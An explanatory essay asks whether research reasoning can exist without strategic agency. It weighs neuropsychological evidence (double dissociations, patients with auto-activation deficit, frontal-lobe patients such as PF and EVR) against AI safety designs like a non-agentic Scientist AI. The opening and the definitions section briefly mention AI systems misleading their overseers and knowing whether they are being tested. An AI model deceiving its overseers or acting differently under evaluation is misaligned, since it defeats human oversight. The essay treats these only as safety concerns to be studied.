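# Can research reasoning exist without strategic agency in a single mind?

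## What the question asks and what a dissociation can show

Research reasoning is the set of mental abilities people use to frame a scientific problem, form hypotheses, test them and change their minds. Strategic agency is the set they use to pursue aims over months or years among other people who have aims of their own. The two normally occur together in people, so everyday experience gives little guidance on whether one can exist without the other. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. An AI that discovers drugs or proves theorems is useful, but it is dangerous if it also pursues its own plans and misleads the people in charge of it. Some designs, such as the proposed Scientist AI, depend on an AI being able to be an excellent researcher without being a strategic actor. Much of the evidence is older than these designs and comes from neurology, where an injury sometimes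 destroys one ability and spares another.

### Research reasoning

"Scientific thinking" can mean thinking about subjects such as atoms or photosynthesis, or it can mean the reasoning that scientists apply to any subject. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, distinguish these senses. Research reasoning is scientific thinking in the second sense, and it consists of framing an open problem, forming hypotheses, drawing inferences, designing tests and revising beliefs.

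An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, described by Dunbar and Klahr, involves most of the five parts of research reasoning. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. Most people guessed "even numbers going up by two". They tried 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, and were told that both fitted. They then announced their rule and were wrong, because any three increasing numbers would have fitted. Participants in this task form a hypothesis, infer what it implies, design a test (a poor one, since 8-10-12 could never have exposed the mistake) and have to revise a belief. They don't frame the problem, because Wason had already done that. Many laboratory tests of reasoning also leave out this part, so a patient with a perfect score on one of them has shown at most four of the five.

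Dunbar and Klahr also hold that scientists reason with the same processes that people use outside science. They cite Francis Crick, who thought that the path to the double helix was "fairly commonplace" and that only the structure itself was remarkable. If they are right, a brain-injured shopkeeper who reasons well on general tests is evidence about research reasoning. Otherwise, the patients who matter most are brain-injured scientists, of whom there are very few.

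Planning complicates the definition because it is part of research. Klahr, Zimmerman and Matlen, in *Improving Students' Scientific Thinking*, describe discovery as a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments, linked by the evaluation of evidence. Searching for experiments includes "planning and carrying out investigations". A mind that could not plan at all therefore could not do research, and no patient is needed to establish that. It is still an open question whether someone can plan an experiment, when the research question has already been chosen and no rival is in the way, without being able to do the planning needed to run a life or a campaign.

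### Strategic agency

Strategic agency is the pursuit of goals across time in a world with other agents. It divides into four parts:

- Self-started goal pursuit: beginning thought or action without a prompt from outside.
- Planning: choosing and ordering steps towards a goal, and changing them as circumstances change.
- Deception: getting another agent to believe something false because the false belief serves one's goal.
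- Situational awareness: knowing what one is and what circumstances one is in. For an AI model, that includes knowing whether people are training it, testing it or using it.

A person who never lies may be unable to lie or disinclined to. This distinction between capacity (what a system can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) applies to each of the four parts.

*Decomposing Agency*, a LessWrong post by owencb (2024), divides agency differently, into goals, implementation capacity (the means to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. For example, someone making tea wants a cup, has hands, knows where the kettle is, and works out that they should go downstairs. Situational awareness is much broader there, since it covers any knowledge of the world that bears on the goal, and this need not include knowing what one is. No good researcher could lack situational awareness in this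 sense.

The post also treats planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a situation and returns an action, which doesn't require wanting anything. A householder can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob the house. The post concedes that it may be hard in practice to build strong general planning without also producing some goal-directedness, and one of its authors later commented that it raises far more questions than it answers. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI risk, as *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* presents it, draws a coarser distinction, in which the worrying systems are agentic and strategically aware.

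Research reasoning is hardest to separate cleanly from agency on the account in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), which describes agency as a profile across seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Learning here means noticing that an outcome differs from what one expected and revising the expectation, which is very close to the belief revision involved in research reasoning. On this account, a mind with research reasoning already has a good deal of agency, and the interesting question is which of the other capacities it can do without.

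### One patient, then two

Neuropsychologists study the normal mind through the effects of brain damage. They call it a single dissociation when one person fails one task but does another normally. A double dissociation adds a second person with the reverse pattern. Here are invented scores for two patients on two tests.

| | Reasoning test | Planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Typical healthy adult | 90 | 90 |
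| Patient P | 90 | 50 |
| Patient Q | 45 | 90 |

Patient P alone is a single dissociation. The injury may have hit a planning mechanism that reasoning does not use, but P's scores could also arise if both tests draw on one shared resource, such as the amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and planning needs more of it. Suppose a healthy person has 100 units of this resource. The reasoning test takes 50 units to do properly, the planning test takes 90, and anyone with less than a test requires loses marks in proportion. If an injury cuts the supply to 50 units, reasoning stays at 90 because 50 units are enough. Planning drops to 50/90 of the healthy score of 90, which is 50, so both scores match P's.

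Explanations of this kind are called resource artefacts. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), gives an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice: a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that people have separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

Patient Q's scores contradict the shared-resource account. Q's reasoning score of 45 is half the healthy score, so Q must have 25 units left. With 25 units, Q's planning score would be 25, but it was 90. Changing how much of the resource each test requires does not remove the contradiction, because P's higher reasoning score means that P must have more of the resource than Q, while Q's higher planning score means the opposite. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) set out the same reasoning as a short proof in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*.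 They study visual awareness and compare experimental conditions rather than patients, but the same logic applies. The argument assumes only that having more of the resource never lowers a score.

The patients have to be compared with each other on each test. As Shallice pointed out, it is not enough that each of them does better on a different test. To put numbers on his argument, suppose both tests draw on a single resource. The planning score falls by 0.9 points for every unit lost, while the reasoning score stays at 90 until fewer than 50 units remain and then drops sharply, reaching 10 at 30 units. A mildly injured patient with 60 units scores 90 on reasoning and 54 on planning. A severely injured patient with 30 units scores 10 on reasoning and 27 on planning. This looks like a double dissociation because the first patient does better on reasoning than on planning and the second does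 the reverse, but the severely injured patient did worse on both tests. In the table above, by contrast, P scores higher than Q on reasoning and Q scores higher than P on planning.

If the cut-off for "normal" is 80 or above, a patient who scores 81 on one task and 79 on another counts as having a dissociation, even though the scores barely differ. Davies reports that John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed that the difference between a patient's two scores should itself be statistically significant.

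Two patients changed the theory of memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the standard model of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and HM had lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two spoken digits but learned new material normally. Shallice told her this was "theoretically impossible", but it was true, and the model had to be replaced by one with another route into long-term memory. The example is a reason to be cautious about arguments from first principles that one mental ability has to pass through another.

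### Weighing a double dissociation against its rivals

Patient Q's case rules out one shared resource, but not every way in which reasoning and planning might share machinery. Davies's main point is that no special rule of inference leads from a double dissociation to separate mechanisms. Like other scientists, neuropsychologists look for the best available explanation, and a double dissociation is evidence for some explanations over others.

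One rival explanation is that reasoning and planning share two resources rather than one. Both tasks need both resources, but reasoning depends heavily on one and planning on the other. Partial damage to either resource then produces one half of the double dissociation.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater gives everyday examples of double dissociations that arise without separate systems. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be silly to infer that prawns and peanuts have separate digestive systems, because digesting them uses almost all the same apparatus and differs only in some fine chemical detail. Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone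 with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but is hopeless at picking fruit. Yet healthy people use their legs and their right hand for both jobs. Researchers have also produced double dissociations by damaging artificial neural networks that have no separate parts for the two tasks.

These examples weaken dissociations as evidence about mental architecture more than they weaken them as evidence on the safety question. However much machinery eating prawns and eating peanuts share, a person can lose the ability to eat one and still eat the other. Someone who wants to remove an ability may only need to find a small component specific to it.

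Davies also notes that neuropsychologists who treat patients as evidence about healthy minds assume that everyone's mind has the same basic layout, and that damage can remove components but not add new ones. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, rejects the idea of fixed components behind these assumptions. On Guiral's account, networks reorganise after an injury, and the same function can continue with different neural support. If so, a patient who still reasons well may be reasoning in a new way. Davies also allows for workarounds, provided they use only components the patient already had.

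Davies examines how much a double dissociation should change our beliefs, using a simplified brain with just two locations. The example compares a theory that one system performs both tasks with a theory that two systems do. All the probabilities are made up for illustration.

If there is one system, the chance that two given patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, the chance depends on where they are. When both spread across the whole brain, an injury tends to damage both, and the chance is again 0.001. When they are in separate places, the chance is 0.1 for patients with injuries in different locations and zero for patients with injuries in the same location, or 0.05 on average. Davies treats the two layouts as equally likely, which gives 0.0255. The double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as probable on the two-system theory as on the one-system theory.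 If a scan shows that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5.

The result still has to be weighed against whatever else is known. Someone who thought one system 100 times likelier than two before seeing the result would still favor one system afterward, but would think it only about four times likelier.

Selection also weakens the evidence, especially in a literature about remarkable individuals. The ratio of 25.5 applies to one pair of patients who were not chosen for their scores. If clinicians instead searched 1,000 independent pairs and published the most striking, they would find at least one double dissociation about 63 per cent of the time with one system and almost every time with two. The ratio would fall to about 1.6, which is very weak evidence. Several patients with the same pattern, or a pattern predicted in advance, would restore much of the evidence's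 strength.

### Three claims, and the direction that matters

People who say that reasoning and agency "dissociate" may be making any of three claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one above it:

1. The existence claim: some mind has research reasoning without strategic agency, or without some part of it.
2. The mechanism claim: research reasoning and strategic agency use different mechanisms.
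3. The acquisition claim: a mind could acquire research reasoning without ever having had strategic agency.

One good patient is enough to establish the existence claim. Chater has doubts about double dissociations, but he accepts that even a single one can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Any theory on which nobody can reason without, say, starting their own trains of thought belongs to such a class. But most losses are partial. Patient P still scored 50 on planning, and a defender of the theory can reply that 50 is plenty to reason with. Answering this reply would take a patient who could not plan at all, rather than more patients like P.

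A safety argument needs only cases in which reasoning survives and agency is lost, since nobody is trying to build an AI that schemes but cannot do science. The reverse cases still matter because of the shared-resource explanation, in which both tasks draw on one general ability and agency is simply the harder task. In the worked example, P passes the reasoning test with 50 units. An excellent researcher would presumably need far more than a clinical test requires, perhaps 95 units, and anyone with 95 units also has a full planning score. If this explanation were right, only weak reasoners could lack agency, and making an AI better at research would also give it agency. Patients like Q, who keep their agency and lose their reasoning, are evidence against this explanation, and the mechanism claim also needs them.

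Patients who were healthy until adulthood provide little evidence for the acquisition claim, even when their scores show a clean dissociation, because they learned to reason while their agency was intact, over years of choosing what to look at, trying things out and wanting to know. Davies notes that two components of a mind can operate independently even if they depended on each other during learning. In one model of reading he discusses, a network has two routes from print to speech, and how much one route learns depends on how much the other already contributes. Damage can later leave either route working alone, even though the two were trained together.

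Chai and Railton give a reason to doubt the acquisition claim. Acting on an expectation is a kind of experiment, since the outcome may prove the expectation wrong, and they conclude that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." They argue that intelligence and agency evolved together for this reason. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers say it improved as they removed human input. This is good evidence that acting is a powerful way to learn, but weaker evidence that it is the only way. Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, which people do not usually count as an agent because it only predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaFold does useful science, but it does only a small part of research reasoning, on a problem that people framed for it, so it does not establish the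 acquisition claim either.

People who lacked an ability from early childhood come closer to the case that matters. *Contributions from specific and general factors to unique deficits*, a study of two people with mathematics learning difficulties, points out that researchers apply double dissociation to developmental disorders, though that use has critics. In a growing brain, a weakness in one component can alter how the others develop, so it is risky to treat such a person as a normal mind with one piece missing. The loss is also narrow. A child who has trouble working out what other people believe still wants things and acts to get them.

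## Patients who reason when asked but start nothing themselves

Some adults with brain damage sit or lie still for hours when left alone. They don't get bored, and many report afterwards that they were thinking about nothing. Yet they give sensible answers when someone asks them a question. Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia, loss of psychic self-activation or athymhormia. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep below the cortex that help to start and regulate movement. Of the four parts of strategic agency, these patients most obviously lack self-started goal pursuit, a much broader loss than being unable to work out what other people believe.

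The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first case in 1981, a patient whose brain damage followed a wasp sting. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of the basal ganglia* (Laplane and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with normal intellectual capacities whose inertia lifted when someone prompted them. *Obsessive-compulsive and other behavioural changes with bilateral basal ganglia lesions* (Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues, 1989) describes eight patients with inertia and preserved intellect.

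A group in Marseille found the same pattern after carbon monoxide poisoning. One of their patients was a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest before she walked home. They found her in the same place after sunset. The doctors wrote that such patients did nothing, not even habitual things, without an outside demand, but performed correctly once they were started.

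### A professor with no questions

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes the case that comes closest to a test of research reasoning. The patient was a 60-year-old university professor, widely respected in his scientific field, who before his illness was often at work by three in the morning. Small strokes in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain took away his drive within a few weeks. "I have no go," he said. He ate on principle and got up because he ought to. He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings, but he never spoke first there.

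Habib followed him for more than seven years, during which the patient never started a conversation. He would sit silently in front of the examiner until the first question, then answer briefly and very appropriately. When the examiner asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always replied, "no idea, no question, no thought at all."

The professor's intellectual functioning was high, his concentration normal and his memory intact. His case is hard to reconcile with the view that people can reason only if they can start their own trains of thought. A milder patient might have kept enough initiative to reason with, but the professor, by his own account, had almost none. An outside question seems to be enough to start reasoning, at least for as long as it takes to answer.

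He did badly fail one test, the one most like research. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by color or by shape, when the examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. As in Wason's 2-4-6 task, the person has to think of a hypothesis, try it and drop it if it fails. After 50 trials the professor had not found even the first rule.

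He may have failed because his strokes damaged his reasoning as well as his motivation, which would make him a weaker example than he first appears. Or he may still have been able to reason, but nothing in the test prompted him to think of another rule. The examiner asked him to sort cards, but he had to come up with new guesses himself. In that case, forming hypotheses is itself partly self-started, and a researcher like him would need someone to tell him to try a different idea. Habib's account doesn't settle which explanation is right.

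Habib describes a cleaner case, reported by another team, of a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay station near the center of the brain that is connected to the basal ganglia. At first his memory and abstract reasoning were impaired too. Those problems gradually disappeared over the next twelve months, but his inertia did not change. He stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up, and he stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped.

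### Why a question works when nothing else does

The usual explanation involves loops that carry signals from the frontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, through the basal ganglia to the thalamus and back. Several such loops run side by side. In a model that Habib calls speculative, one loop handles movement, another handles thought, and a third, the limbic loop, carries information about what is rewarding or unpleasant and drives the other two. If damage stops the limbic loop, the other two still work, but nothing inside the person sets them going. A question can still start them, perhaps because speech reaches the language areas of the cortex and these can activate the frontal lobe directly, as Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* (2005) explains.

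Laplane favored a different account, in which the basal ganglia supply the frontal cortex with general activation and damage to them leaves it underactive. Scans of brain metabolism in seven of the eight patients from 1989 supported this account, showing low activity in the prefrontal cortex. The disagreement matters here because Laplane's account resembles the shared-resource explanation of dissociations. If initiative and reasoning depend on the same supply of activation, initiative may fail first, and prompting may temporarily increase the supply.

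The salesman's recovery counts against that view, because he regained his reasoning but not his initiative. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer with the same inertia, also counts against it, because his scan showed no significant change in blood flow to the frontal cortex. But the salesman's scans showed reduced blood flow in part of the frontal cortex throughout the year, so neither account explains every patient neatly.

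*Drowning Mr. M* takes its title from a man who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He apparently understood that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he did not kick until his daughter jumped in after him.

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) reports an experiment on this gap between valuing something and acting on it. Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen with Parkinson's disease squeezed a hand grip. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and the two groups did equally well. In the other, where a harder squeeze could win more money, the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the amount on offer, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet the two groups did not differ in the sweat response of their skin, a measure of emotional reaction. The patients with auto-activation deficit seem to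 have registered what the money was worth without squeezing any harder for it.

At least some of these patients' preferences survive, but they no longer lead to action without help. The patients are therefore a weaker precedent than they might seem for a system that has no aims at all.

### How empty the empty mind is

*Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* (Baars, 2002) describes people with the condition as "frozen in an eternal calm" and unable to think on their own. The evidence for this is mostly what patients say, and a patient who forgot their idle thoughts would give the same answer as one who had none. Of the 13 patients in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013), six had a complete mental blank while awake, one had a partial blank, and six had no blank despite having the syndrome.

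The study's main purpose was to find out whether these patients dream. The researchers monitored them and 13 healthy people over two nights and woke them during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Ninety-two per cent of the healthy participants reported something going through their minds. Only four of the patients did, but two of those four had a mental blank during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing bizarre or emotional. The researchers suggest that during REM sleep the brainstem stimulates the cortex and produces simple images, much as another person's question produces thoughts during the day. If so, the signal that starts mental activity need not come from another person or from anything that resembles a goal.

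Some patients also start activities unprompted, though not useful ones. One of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another lay in bed counting ceiling tiles. Habib regards such compulsions as inessential to the syndrome, but they are a reason to doubt that people who lose ordinary motivation always stay inactive until someone asks them something.

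### When motivation comes back and reasoning does not

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose recovery was the opposite of the salesman's. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke from a 15-day coma with no drive and, he said, a completely empty mind. He also had trouble with executive functions, the abilities people use to control their thinking, such as switching between rules or holding back a habitual response. Four months after the overdose, he was too inert to finish the tests.

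By three years he was choosing films and going shopping on his own, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent since the 15-month examination. He still depended on other people to plan anything complicated. His test scores changed much less than his drive:

| Test | Typical healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 100 | 99 | 92 |
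| Delayed recall of words, without cues | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Sorting rules named correctly | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Cards sorted after an abstract hint | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Cards sorted after an explicit hint | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |

In Raven's matrices, a person has to find the missing piece of a pattern. The test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. LD's score was average at 15 months, when his drive was still very low, and it did not rise when his drive returned. This is good evidence that a person with very little initiative can solve problems they are given at an ordinary level.

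LD could hardly name any sorting rules himself, but with a hint he sorted as well as healthy people do. His difficulty was in finding the rules rather than applying them. It persisted after much of his drive had come back, which suggests that lack of initiative was not the main cause, at least in his case. This lends some support to the first reading of the professor's failure, that the strokes damaged the professor's reasoning directly.

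Riveros and colleagues describe LD's cognitive problems as stable, which is fair for memory and rule-naming. But at the later examination he produced three times as many words for a given letter. This test requires people to keep coming up with their own answers, so returning drive ought to improve their scores. The recovery of LD's drive was less separate from his cognitive recovery than the main finding suggests.

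Riveros and colleagues also cite two patients who together form a double dissociation. One had damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus, another of the basal ganglia, and lost motivation without any executive problems. The other had damage to its upper part and had executive problems without losing self-activation. A single shared resource can't easily explain both patients. Their injuries were also in different places, an arrangement that roughly doubled the strength of the evidence in Davies's worked example. The pattern fits anatomical research and brain imaging of healthy people, which link the lower circuits to motivation and the upper ones to cognitive control.

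Such clean cases are rare, however, and the well-known patients are a selected group. Riveros and colleagues found very few in the literature, and Habib thinks the syndrome much more often comes with problems of memory or attention. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost self-activation, had executive problems and confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Damage to the basal ganglia does not reliably remove initiative either. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) reports loss of initiative in 28 per cent of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus and in only 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus.

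### The comparison with a system that only answers questions

People with auto-activation deficit are probably the closest human counterpart to an AI that answers questions and otherwise does nothing, which is roughly what some designers of safe AI want to build. The resemblance is strongest over a few minutes, when a patient answers a question well and then does nothing until the next one.

Research takes much longer than that. According to Scientific American, patients can get through tests of intelligence and memory, but only with repeated encouragement from the examiner. The examiner in these studies therefore supplies the persistence, and also chooses the problem, decides when an answer is good enough and moves on to the next item. These are large parts of the work in a research project. If someone had led the professor to a discovery through a long series of well-chosen questions, that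 person would deserve much of the credit.

A better test would use prompts with no content. An examiner could give a scientist with this condition an open problem in their own field and say only "go on" every few minutes. If good hypotheses and experiments followed, the scientist would lack little more than a cue to continue, which a timer could supply. If the scientist stalled until the examiner offered ideas, the reasoning would depend partly on self-started thought. None of these studies tried this. Habib mentions the professor's routine teaching after his strokes but no original research.

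These patients have clearly lost the tendency to begin things, but they may still have much of the capacity for other parts of strategic agency, such as planning and self-knowledge. Left alone, they make no plans, but Scientific American reports that with encouragement they can carry out complex activities as well as before. They can also show some awareness of their situation. LD knew that he was ill, and other patients discuss their strange behavior rationally when asked. None of the studies tested whether the patients could deceive.

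The professor, like the other patients, learned to reason before he fell ill, and there is some evidence that people learn less well after losing the drive to start things. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020) reviews adynamia, a related condition in which people often know what they want to do but can't get started. They have particular difficulty with new activities that involve many steps, and they find it harder to learn coping strategies and to use the skills they practiced in rehabilitation. A person who had never had any initiative might therefore never have become a professor, though constant prompting from a teacher could perhaps partly compensate.

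## Patients with high intelligence who cannot plan open-ended work

People with auto-activation deficit often reason well once an examiner has chosen a problem and keeps them working on it. Other patients start things readily and do well on intelligence tests, but fail when they have to organize the work themselves. Many of them have damage near the front of the frontal lobes. According to *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, the neurologist Marsel Mesulam used the word "mystery" for such people, who pass standard tests of intellect, memory and problem-solving while their everyday lives are badly disturbed. If these patients have really kept their ability to reason but lost their ability to plan, research reasoning can survive without a central part of strategic agency.

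### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Standard tests specify more of the problem than daily life does. In 1964 Walter Reitman classified problems by how fully they specify the starting point, the goal and the steps between them. A well-structured problem specifies all three, and an ill-structured problem leaves some of them open. *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (Goel, Grafman and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the difference with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which is well-structured, and the ill-structured task of designing a toy airplane.

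| | Tower of Hanoi | Toy airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Discs of different sizes on a peg | Paper, wood or steel? |
| Goal | The same discs on another peg | How large? Does it have to fly? |
| Permitted steps | Move one disc at a time, never onto a smaller one | Fold, cut, or steal a competitor's design? |

Goel (2014) points out in *Creative brains* that the constraints on an ill-structured problem are also negotiable. A client may agree to a bigger budget, for example, whereas the rule against moving two discs at once is part of what defines the Tower of Hanoi.

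Most research starts out ill-structured. A biologist who wonders why a drug helps only some patients has to decide which facts matter, what would count as an answer, and which methods to try. Wason's number task is much closer to the Tower of Hanoi than to this kind of research.

### An architect who could not design

Patient PF was an accomplished architect who had trained at Yale. A tumor growing from the membranes around the brain damaged his right prefrontal cortex. His career and personal life fell apart, and in his mid-50s he was living with his mother again.

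Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman, who published the case in 2000, found little sign of this collapse in his test results. His full-scale IQ was 125, higher than that of about 95 per cent of people. He performed normally on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the professor with auto-activation deficit never found even the first rule. He solved all 14 problems in the Tower of London, a variant of the Tower of Hanoi in which a person moves beads between pegs to match a target arrangement.

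PF also played Twenty Questions efficiently. A good player asks questions that rule out about half of the remaining possibilities whatever the answer is, and twenty such questions are enough to pick out one object from about a million. Choosing these questions is close to designing a good experiment, which most of Wason's participants failed to do when they tried 8-10-12.

Goel and Grafman then gave PF a task from his own profession, which was to redesign their laboratory in a session of about two hours. They gave the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education. Both men thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers coded what they said by stage of work: structuring the problem, preliminary design, refinement or detailing.

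The healthy architect began with abstractions, considering how people would move around the laboratory, then how they would organize themselves socially, then which spaces should be permanent and which temporary. Halfway through the session, he had turned these ideas into a floor plan he thought reasonable. He kept the outer part of it, tried two new arrangements for the center, chose one and worked out the details.

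PF understood the task and even remarked that "this is a very simple problem." He drew the existing laboratory from memory as accurately as the other architect did, and he used his professional knowledge skilfully while structuring the problem, but then he got stuck. He began a preliminary design only after two thirds of the session had passed, and he produced only three unrelated fragments. He was arranging furniture from the start. He developed none of the fragments, used none of his earlier abstract thinking in them, and never reached the detailing stage.

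He could describe what was wrong. He said that even as a student he would have drawn sketches on top of sketches, each building on the last, but now he had "three or four contradictory directions with not a kind of anchor".

Goel explains the failure by distinguishing two ways of moving from one idea to the next. A vertical transformation produces a more detailed version of the same idea, as when an architect adds measurements to a floor plan. A lateral transformation produces a slightly different idea, as when an architect goes from thinking about how people move around a room to thinking about where they will meet. Lateral transformations are easiest while an idea is vague, because a vague sketch can turn into many things. On Goel's account, PF made his ideas too concrete too early and so could not develop them.

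This account rests on only one patient and one healthy architect, and other healthy architects may work quite differently. Goel and Grafman also raised depression as a complication. Depression can reduce effort, and designing a laboratory takes much more sustained effort than solving a short puzzle, so PF's good scores on other tasks don't rule it out. But depression doesn't easily explain why he analyzed the problem skilfully and then stopped just when he had to develop an idea.

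Goel and Grafman were also cautious about PF's result on a computerized Tower of Hanoi, which leaves the Tower of London as the main evidence that he could still plan several moves ahead. But Goel and colleagues argued in 1997 that people do not need to look ahead to solve the Tower of Hanoi, because a computer program can follow the usual strategies without searching several moves deep. Looking ahead isn't enough either, since the solver has to spot a move that seems to go backwards. If the same is true of the Tower of London, PF's 14 correct solutions don't necessarily show that he could plan.

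### Simple errands and forgotten intentions

Shallice and his fellow neuropsychologist Paul Burgess built tests that are open-ended in the way daily life is. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) reports how three patients with head injuries did on two of them. In the errands test, the patients went to a London shopping street with a list of things to do, such as buying a brown loaf and finding information to write on a postcard. They had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible. In the six-element test, they had 15 minutes to work on six small tasks in any order.

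None of the individual tasks was difficult, and all three patients had IQ scores above 112 (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025, *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*). Yet all three had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on one task. Someone who has 15 minutes for six tasks and spends ten minutes on the first has only a minute left for each of the others.

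Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations, so these patients differ from people with auto-activation deficit. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not bring them back to mind after a delay without a reminder in front of them. Chau and colleagues describe another patient, ZP, with a similar problem. He had to respond whenever a certain cue appeared while doing another task, and he missed the cue more often than healthy people did, although he could repeat the instructions accurately.

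A scientist with this difficulty might forget to return to a half-finished experiment, but a calendar or a colleague could provide the reminder. PF would have been much harder to help this way, because a reminder would not have enabled him to develop a sketch. The three patients are therefore better evidence than PF that a person can lose some of the planning ability needed to run a life and still reason about a problem.

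Only two of the three did well on other tests of frontal function, so the third may have had wider problems. Low fluid intelligence is unlikely to fully explain impairments in multitasking. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports that these impairments persist in several conditions after researchers control for fluid intelligence.

### Good answers and bad decisions

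EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumor pressing on both his frontal lobes. Surgery to remove it left damage to the lobes' undersides and lower inner surfaces. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985, and Loring and Meador retell it in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006). EVR went back to work after three months, then left to start a building business with a man his old firm had fired, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganization, though they had no complaint about his basic skills. He was divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he drove to each one to see how busy it was.

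Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, on scales where 100 is average. He completed all six stages of the card-sorting test in only 70 sorts. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and that psychotherapy could help.

He also gave sensible answers to questions about how people should behave. In one story, a psychiatrist refused to treat a patient who had once resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR replied that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient's illness, not to judge what the patient had done. Eslinger and Damasio thought that EVR still knew the normal patterns of social behavior and could recall them when asked, but that real situations did not bring them to mind. In Shallice and Burgess's similar explanation, the missing step is also retrieval without a prompt.

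EVR is a better example of intact reasoning alongside poor judgment than of a mind without strategic agency. He kept starting things. He hoped to marry a socialite 14 years older and tried to persuade her to back a luxury travel business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. The plan was poor, but he had a goal and tried to influence another person to reach it. Damage that makes someone bad at planning doesn't necessarily make them passive, and EVR's initiative contributed to his losses.

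EVR's good answers also depended on what he had learned before the tumor. Loring and Meador contrast him with two people who suffered prefrontal damage in infancy. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a tumor removed at three months. As adults, neither could keep a job, and both stole. Unlike EVR, they could not give the socially appropriate answer even when asked, presumably because they had never learned it. This is only indirect evidence against the acquisition claim, since the missing knowledge was social rather than scientific.

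### Holiday plans and household budgets

Selection bias is less of a worry in studies of larger groups, because researchers recruited those patients by the site or cause of their injury.

The 1997 study by Goel, Grafman and colleagues compared ten men with frontal damage, whose average IQ was about 101, with ten healthy people. Each participant helped a fictional young couple plan how to balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. The patients' individual steps were as good as the healthy participants', but they organized the overall plan poorly. They struggled with the lack of right answers and found it hard to judge their own progress. They always stopped before they had filled in the details and met all four goals.

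Later studies used trip planning as the task. Goel, Vartanian and colleagues (2013), in *Lesions to right prefrontal cortex impair real-world planning through premature commitments*, asked Italian participants to plan a week in Italy for an American couple who had $3,500 to spend and different interests. The study compared four groups of five people: patients with right prefrontal damage, patients with left prefrontal damage, patients with damage further back in the brain, and healthy people. Only the patients with right prefrontal damage produced worse plans than the healthy group. These patients worked on precise details from the start and committed very early to poor solutions.

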